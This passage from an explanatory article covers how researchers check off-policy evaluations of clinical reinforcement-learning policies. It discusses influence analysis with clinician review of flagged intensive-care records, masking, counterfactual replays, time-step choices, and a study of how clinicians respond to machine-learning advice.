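If any transitions exceed it, a clinician judges whether a patient in each recorded state, given the recorded treatment, would be likely to end up in the recorded next state. If the clinician accepts all of them, researchers can keep some confidence in the estimate. If the clinician rejects one, researchers can declare the estimate unreliable, remove the record and recompute, or restrict their claims to patients whose estimates do not depend on that record.

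Researchers can sometimes reject an evaluation before any clinician reviews it, because an influential transition leads to a state where no similar patient received the treatment that the evaluation policy would give next. The estimate then depends on a sequence of transitions that ends for lack of data. Nearest-neighbour FQE assigns zero future reward beyond such a dead end, and if all rewards are zero or negative, as when they penalize low blood pressure, zero is the best possible score. Real endings, such as discharge and death, also have no next step, so researchers have to distinguish them from gaps in the data.

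A dead end shows which data are missing. The estimators in *CANDOR* (2024) fill such gaps with experts' predictions of the reward for treatments that patients did not receive. One of the three proposed estimators was fairly robust to errors in these predictions, but the other two could be less accurate than an estimate that ignored the experts.

Review also takes time, so the method is designed to show clinicians as few records as possible. Influential transitions often come in sequences. Suppose only one recorded patient reached a high reward, by a route that no other patient took. Every step on that route is influential, because the reward can't be reached if any step is removed. Gottesman and colleagues show the clinician one transition to represent the whole sequence. This is enough to find out whether the estimate depends on the sequence, but the error may be in a different step, so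 the clinician also needs to see the steps before and after it.

### Tests on simulated patients

In a small navigation example, an agent moves across a map and earns rewards along its usual path. The researchers deleted most of the records in two regions, one on the path and one that led to no reward, and repeated the experiment 200 times. Influence was much higher in the thinned region on the path than where records were plentiful. It was close to zero in the other thinned region because the records there, though they had few neighbours, contributed nothing to the value.

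The main test uses the cancer simulator from the 2019 paper. The evaluation policy gives chemotherapy for 15 months and then stops until month 30. The behaviour policy is the same except that it chooses at random 30% of the time. Gottesman and colleagues present four datasets, all with the 5% threshold.

| Dataset | Error in value | Transitions flagged | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many records, no randomness in the disease | Under 1% | None | Appears reliable |
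| Fewer records, no randomness | 38% | A sequence that ends in a dead end | Cannot be evaluated |
| Some randomness | 8% | Several, all on the expected course of the disease | Expert would accept |
| More randomness | 23% | Several that start near the expected course and then leave it sharply | Expert would reject |

The diagnoses match the errors well, but no clinician took part. In the last two rows, the researchers judged for themselves what an expert would decide, using a plot that also showed the simulator's expected course. Each case had only one dataset, so the test also can't measure how often the check would miss a bad estimate or raise a false alarm.

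In the last case, the simulator makes no recording errors, so the extreme patients show real outcomes of the simulated disease. An expert would be right to distrust an estimate that depends on a few of them, but deleting them and recomputing the estimate is riskier, because a treatment that seriously harms one patient in a hundred would look safer without that patient.

Gottesman and colleagues also applied three importance-sampling estimators to a single cancer dataset, and the five most influential trajectories were different for each estimator. A trajectory's influence depends on the estimator as well as the data, so a clinician who has reviewed and approved the records behind an FQE estimate would still have to review those behind an importance-sampling estimate from the same patients.

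### Errors that no single removal reveals

An estimate can depend on very few patients even when no single patient has much influence on it. Suppose 25 patients share all the weight in an importance-sampling estimate, and all survive with the same total reward. Removing any one of them changes nothing, so the influence check flags nobody. The never-treat policy in the 2018 study came close to this, because its estimate relied on mildly ill patients who mostly survived. Researchers therefore still need to check the effective sample size and examine which patients have weight in the estimate.

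Similar false records can also hide each other's influence. If a state has two neighbours, both with a false target of 9, its value is 9. Removing either one leaves the value at 9, so the formula gives (9 − 9)/(2 − 1) = 0. Removing both leaves no estimate. Such pairs can easily occur in hospital data, because researchers often fill gaps with a patient's last measurement, which can copy one faulty reading into several transitions.

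Statisticians call this masking. In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) prove that masking can be complete even when fitting a straight line through the origin. As two outliers that are close together move further from the other points, the effect of removing either one tends to zero, because the other holds the line in place. Removing both can still change the slope substantially.

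The natural remedy is to remove records in groups, but there are too many groups to try. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, calculate that a dataset of 400 has more than a billion subsets of four, which would take 33 years to test at one second each. Their approximation gives each record a weight, calculates how fast the result changes as that weight falls, and adds up the largest effects. They applied it to well-known economics studies and reversed several conclusions by removing less than 1% of the data. In a study of small loans in Mexico, removing one household out of about 16,500 changed the sign of the estimated effect on profit, a sensitivity that the standard errors did not reveal.

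Adding up single effects does not solve masking, however. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, 1,000 points had a downward slope and 10 outliers turned the overall slope upward. The approximation chose a mixture of ordinary points and outliers, and removing them did not reverse the slope. A greedy search, which removes the most influential record, refits and repeats, found all 10 outliers. It passed all of their tests, but Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give a five-point example in which it fails. The search first removes the most influential single point and cannot put it back, but that point is not among the three whose joint removal changes the estimate most. Konrad and Kuschnig also present a fast exact method for certain regression estimates, but it does not carry over directly to FQE, where effects pass through later states.

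Greedy search would also struggle with the two false neighbours above, since removing the first has no effect and the search would therefore pass over it. Removing groups chosen in advance, such as all of a patient's transitions, is more promising and would catch a faulty reading that had spread through one stay. *D'BEAST* (2026) reports that Deshmukh and colleagues did this for a related purpose, tracing a trained agent's decisions to its data, by retraining the agent while leaving out one cluster of similar trajectories at a time.

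No choice of groups helps if the same bias affects every record. For example, a hidden confounder can make a treatment look worse than it is in every patient who received it, so removing any one of a hundred such neighbours leaves the same bias in the other 99. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) presents one method for handling such bias. Researchers assume a limit on how strongly a hidden factor affects treatment, and the method gives the highest and lowest values consistent with that limit. It is designed for cases where the hidden factor matters mainly at one decision.

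### Replaying a patient's stay

A year before the influence paper, Oberst and Sontag (2019) proposed another way to choose cases for experts to review, in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. Their method flags whole stays in which its model predicts that the evaluation policy would have changed the outcome. It infers which random events could have produced the patient's actual course, then holds them fixed and changes only the treatments, whereas an ordinary simulation draws new random events for each run. A reviewer can then compare what happened to a patient with what the model predicts would have happened under the evaluation policy.

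Oberst and Sontag tested this on a simulated sepsis ward with four vital signs and three treatments. The behaviour policy was nearly optimal and took account of diabetes and blood glucose, but they hid both from the learning algorithm. From 1,000 trajectories, the algorithm learned a policy that was worse than the behaviour policy, although weighted importance sampling and a fitted model both estimated that it was better.

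In about 10% of the trajectories, the patient died but the model predicted that the new policy would have saved them. Oberst and Sontag examined one of these patients alongside the hidden glucose readings and found that the policy would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low. The model had no glucose data, and in it, patients whose other three vital signs were normal usually went home once treatment stopped. Influence analysis would probably have missed this error, since it was spread over about 100 patients and no single patient had much effect on the estimate. The reviewer could spot it in the replay only by having information that the model lacked, as a doctor with the full chart might.

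Gottesman and colleagues object that this method does not show which part of a stay needs scrutiny. More seriously, the replay depends on a causal assumption that no data can test. Many causal models give the same average results for a treatment but different answers about what would have happened to a particular patient. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) calculate the full range of these answers in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*. In one small example, Oberst and Sontag's model gives one outcome a probability of 0.35, while other models that fit equally well give anything from 0 to 1. Two further assumptions narrow the range to exactly 0.4, but they are also untestable. Influence analysis needs no such assumption, because it only measures how a calculation changes when a record is removed.

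A replay can help a reviewer find faults even if its prediction is wrong. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) compared stays simulated by an existing sepsis model with real ones, choosing cases where the model recommended unexpectedly aggressive treatment or predicted surprisingly good results. The paper found that the model was biased towards discharge and predicted that some patients would go home while still on vasopressors, which is clinically implausible. The model also favoured high vasopressor doses, possibly because few patients had received them.

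## A clinician's review of flagged intensive-care records

For the last experiment in the 2020 paper, Gottesman and colleagues applied the influence check to records of real patients from MIMIC-III and showed flagged transitions to an intensivist, a doctor who specialises in intensive care. No clinician had taken part in the simulator tests. The patients had acute hypotension (dangerously low blood pressure), which doctors treat with fluids and vasopressors, as they do in sepsis. Randomised trials provide little good evidence on how to manage it, and doctors follow no standard approach.

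### From hospital stays to decisions

The researchers selected adults who had spent at least 24 hours in a medical intensive-care unit and had at least seven mean arterial pressure readings of 65 mmHg or lower. They used only the first 48 hours of each stay, because the intensivist advised that doctors often treat later hypotension very differently. This left 1,733 stays. To save computing time, they used 346 of these to learn a policy and another 346, with 6,863 transitions, to evaluate it.

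The lab's earlier sepsis study divided stays into four-hour intervals. In this study, the researchers instead placed decision points at the times when clinicians started, stopped or changed a treatment. Hospitals rarely record a decision not to treat, so the researchers also added a decision point when blood pressure fell below 60 mmHg and there was no other decision point within an hour. They then added more decision points until no gap was longer than four hours. Each action combines one of four fluid levels with one of four vasopressor levels, which gives 16 actions. The state has 29 variables: 11 measurements, 8 indicators of which measurements staff had taken, and 10 summaries of earlier treatment.

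The reward depends on blood pressure at the next decision. It is 0 at 65 mmHg or above, −0.05 at 60, −0.15 at 55 and −1 at 40, with straight lines between these points. If the patient is producing at least 30 mL of urine an hour, any pressure of 55 or above scores 0, since mild hypotension is less worrying in a patient who is otherwise stable. Very low readings therefore dominate the total. A reading of 50 scores about −0.43, nearly as low as nine readings of 60 combined.

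For most measurements, the state contains the latest value, but for blood pressure it contains the lowest value since the previous decision. This helps to capture dangerous episodes, but it also means that a falsely low reading will usually enter the state, because it will usually be the lowest in its interval. A falsely high reading enters only if staff took no other reading in that interval.

The evaluation policy recommends whatever clinicians most often did in the 50 most similar recorded states, so it represents a tool that advises doctors to follow common practice. The researchers worked with the intensivist to choose the measure of similarity. For example, blood pressure, urine output and level of consciousness each have a weight of 15, while creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, has a weight of 3. The researchers estimated the policy's value with nearest-neighbour FQE.

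### What the intensivist saw

Six transitions exceeded the 5% threshold, two of them from the same stay. The researchers plotted each one with the steps before and after it, showing the treatments, blood pressure, urine output and level of consciousness. They report the intensivist's judgement on two of the six.

In one flagged transition, the patient's blood pressure had dropped sharply, but no treatment was given. Removing this transition would change the policy's estimated value by 29%. Just before and after it, the patient had stable blood pressure and normal urine output and was alert. The intensivist concluded that the low reading was probably either a measurement error or a brief dip of no clinical importance. The researchers replaced the reading with the patient's most recent normal value, 80 mmHg, and reran FQE and the influence check, after which the transition no longer exceeded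 the threshold.

A record like this can distort an estimate because it seems to show a patient in danger recovering without treatment. FQE then applies that result to similar patients whenever the policy recommends no treatment. The low reading also reduces the previous step's reward, which depends on the pressure at this step.

In the other case, the patient's level of consciousness fell suddenly and blood pressure worsened, but the records showed no treatment until the next step. The intensivist attributed the delay to an error in the recorded time. The researchers moved two fluid treatments one step earlier, and this transition also fell below the threshold.

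### What the corrections can show

The experiment shows that the check can find suspicious records that affect an estimate, and that a clinician can explain them from a few plots. The six flagged transitions make up less than 0.1% of the evaluation data, so the review takes little time. A confidence interval might have shown that the estimate was uncertain, but it would not have identified a particular blood-pressure reading.

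The fall in influence after each correction does not show that the correction was right. Replacing an unusual value with a common one usually gives a record more neighbours, so its influence would tend to fall even if the original value had been accurate. The dip in pressure may have been real, as the intensivist allowed, although a slide in Doshi-Velez's 2021 lecture described it without qualification: "low MAP [mean arterial pressure] is a bad reading". The late treatment may have been real too, because staff can take time to respond. If so, the correction made treatment appear earlier than it was, possibly by hours.

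Gottesman and colleagues do not report the policy's estimated value before or after the corrections. Nobody knows its true value either, so the experiment cannot show that the corrections made the estimate more accurate.

Correcting only influential records can even make an estimate worse. Suppose one false record raises an estimate by 6% and four others each lower it by 1.5%. The errors cancel, but the check flags only the first record, and correcting it leaves the estimate 6% too low. It would be safer to treat each flagged error as a sign of a wider problem and apply the same correction throughout the data. For example, researchers could ignore any very low pressure reading that the next reading does not confirm, whichever patient it came from.

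The review also had only one reviewer, a collaborator who had advised on the data processing and the similarity weights. The researchers did not compare the flagged transitions with unflagged ones, so it is unclear whether influential records are more likely than others to contain errors. Hospital data have many faults, so a doctor who looked at six random transitions might also have found some. A stronger test would give independent clinicians a mixture of flagged and unflagged records, some with planted errors, without telling them which were which.

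The number of flagged transitions also depends on the setup. More than 1,000 eligible stays went unused, and adding them to the evaluation would have given many records more neighbours and probably reduced those records' influence. The evaluated policy followed common practice, and the check would probably flag more transitions and find more dead ends for a more novel policy.

### Timing problems across whole datasets

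The apparently late treatment may be an example of a common problem. Many studies divide a stay into fixed intervals and combine everything that happens in each one. Suppose a doctor gives a vasopressor in the first hour of a four-hour interval and the patient's blood pressure recovers by the third. If the state and action both come from that interval, the data may show a doctor giving a vasopressor to a patient with normal blood pressure. The state should describe the patient before the doctor chose the treatment, but here it partly reflects the treatment's effect.

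The lab's 2018 sepsis study took the state and action from the same interval. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) instead pairs each state with the treatment in the following interval. *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) cites a paper on temporal misalignment in RL for sepsis, *Off by a beat* by Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo (2026). Sonali Parbhoo also co-authored the influence paper.

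The length of the time step also matters. Of the 13 sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list, 10 used only four-hour steps, following an influential 2018 paper. One of the exceptions, which Doshi-Velez co-wrote, found that one-hour steps considerably changed the learned policy. Sun and Tang prepared data from 18,377 MIMIC-III stays with steps of one, two, four and eight hours, and learned policies from each version. With survival scored as 100 and death as 0, the clinicians' policy had a value of 94.09.

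The table gives results for their more stable group of policies, with each policy tested at the step size used to learn it.

| Step size | Effective sample size | Estimated value (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 48 | 95.8 (93.5 to 97.9) |
| 2 hours | 81 | 95.2 (92.6 to 97.1) |
| 4 hours | 162 | 94.9 (92.5 to 96.7) |
| 8 hours | 306 | 94.1 (92.0 to 95.7) |

Shorter steps follow events more closely but make the importance weights vary much more, because an 80-hour record has 80 one-hour steps and only 10 eight-hour ones. The effective sample sizes also reflect Sun and Tang's selection rule, which set a different minimum for each step size.

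Sun and Tang conclude that policies learned with one- or two-hour steps had the best overall performance and stability. The evidence for this is weak, because all four intervals in the table include the clinicians' value. In tests on one-hour data, the one-hour policy scored 95.8 and the eight-hour policy 93.3, but their intervals also overlap.

A policy that learns from data with fixed time steps may also perform badly in a hospital, where the time between decisions varies. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a simulated trial in which such policies adapted poorly to irregular timing. Standard retrospective evaluation could not detect this weakness when the evaluation data had the same fixed steps. Influence analysis would probably miss it too, because it misses any bias that affects every record.

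The trial's researchers recommend methods that preserve the natural intervals between decisions. The hypotension study did this in part by placing decisions at treatment times. The lab has also studied models in which the time between decisions can vary, including in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Semi-Markov Decision Processes with Neural ODEs* (Du, Futoma and Doshi-Velez, 2020).

### Do explanations help clinicians catch wrong advice?

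Influence review depends on clinicians noticing when something on a screen is wrong. The lab's best evidence on that ability comes from a different task. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier, Doshi-Velez and colleagues asked 220 US clinicians, most of them in psychiatry, to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients.

Each clinician saw 17 scenarios in random order. Five had no recommendation. The other 12 included one presented as the output of a machine-learning model, although the researchers had written it themselves so that they could control the errors. Eight recommendations were correct and four were wrong. One of the wrong ones was venlafaxine for a patient with hypertensive heart disease, for whom guidelines prefer other drugs.

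The advice came with one of four kinds of explanation:

- no explanation
- a placebo, which said only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes
- a feature-based explanation, which listed four items from the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction
- a heuristic explanation, which gave relevant prescribing rules, such as preferring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia

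For each patient, five experienced specialists had rated 24 drugs as 0, 0.5 or 1. A clinician's score was the specialists' most common rating of the drug the clinician chose. The average score was 0.357 without advice, and the table gives the averages with advice.

| Explanation | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 |
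| Heuristic | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Wrong advice lowered the average score to 0.299, a statistically significant drop. Correct advice raised it to 0.384, but this gain was not significant. Over all 12 scenarios with advice, clinicians scored 0.356, almost the same as without it. If they had followed every recommendation, they would have scored 0.667.

The explanations did not reliably help clinicians reject wrong advice. Scores were highest with heuristic explanations, but only slightly higher than for wrong advice with no explanation, and the confidence intervals overlapped widely. With feature-based explanations, clinicians did significantly worse than without any advice. This does not prove that the explanations caused harm, because the score was not clearly lower than for wrong advice with no explanation (0.262 compared with 0.298, with overlapping intervals).

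Clinicians' impressions did not reliably reflect their performance. Their confidence was about 3.6 or 3.7 out of 5 whether the advice was right, wrong or absent. They rated wrong advice as only slightly less helpful than correct advice, at 3.40 compared with 3.52. Those who knew the most about machine learning followed the recommendations far less often, but greater familiarity with it was associated with slightly lower scores.

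The experiment tested treatment choice on an online form, so it did not measure how well clinicians would judge flagged records. A clinician reviewing those records has to decide whether a recorded event is believable, which may be easier than choosing the best of 24 drugs. The results still give a reason to test the review with many clinicians before relying on it, and to measure whether they catch real errors as well as whether they find the display useful.

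### What the lab asks of experts

In the 2021 lecture, Doshi-Velez presented influence review as part of a broader plan for validating policies learned from existing records. One part is statistical and includes OPE and tests of sensitivity and robustness. The other makes policies easier for people to inspect, through examples or rules. She advised listeners to "turn to humans when the statistics cannot tell you more". Influence review combines the two, because a calculation selects the records and a clinician judges them.

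Experts can also choose between policies when the data don't show which is better. The lab developed methods that look for several policies with high estimated values and clearly different treatments, excluding actions that are rare or absent in the records. The clinician then chooses among these policies.

The lecture also reports an experiment in which participants saw some of a policy's actions and predicted what it would do in another situation. They used different methods for a grid world and for HIV treatment, so a display that works well in a toy problem may not work for medical records.

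*Generalizing Off-Policy Evaluation From a Causal Perspective For Sequential Decision-Making* (Parbhoo, Joshi and Doshi-Velez, 2021) examines which questions researchers can answer from records. Standard OPE estimates how future patients would do on average under a new policy, which is possible if the records have good coverage and no hidden confounders. Doctors may also want to know whether past patients would have survived on a different drug. This is harder to answer because the patients who received the other drug may have differed in ways that nobody recorded.

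Parbhoo and colleagues show how a trial can help when there are two drugs and two possible outcomes. The survival rate that patients on the old drug would have had on the new one is

(S − Sₙ × pₙ) / pₒ

Here S is the survival rate if everyone took the new drug, Sₙ is the recorded rate among those who took it, and pₙ and pₒ are the shares of patients on the new and old drugs. Suppose 40% took the new drug and 80% of them survived. If a randomised trial in the same population finds that 70% survive on the new drug, the answer is (0.70 − 0.80 × 0.40) / 0.60, or about 63%. The records supply every number except S. When hidden factors may have influenced the choice of drug, no number of similar records can determine S without further assumptions.

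Parbhoo and colleagues suggest that experts can help with such gaps by saying which assumptions are medically reasonable, providing models of a disease from earlier experiments, or identifying a missing confounder that a hospital could start to record. Experts can also judge how strongly a hidden factor might affect treatment, which lets researchers calculate a range of possible values. The paper lists influence review separately, among the methods for problems caused by limited data. A clinician's confirmation that a flagged record is accurate therefore does not show whether a hidden confounder has biased the estimate.

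According to the paper, validating OPE estimates is the least explored of these roles for human feedback. The paper cites the 2020 influence method, but neither it nor the lecture reports a user study of the method.
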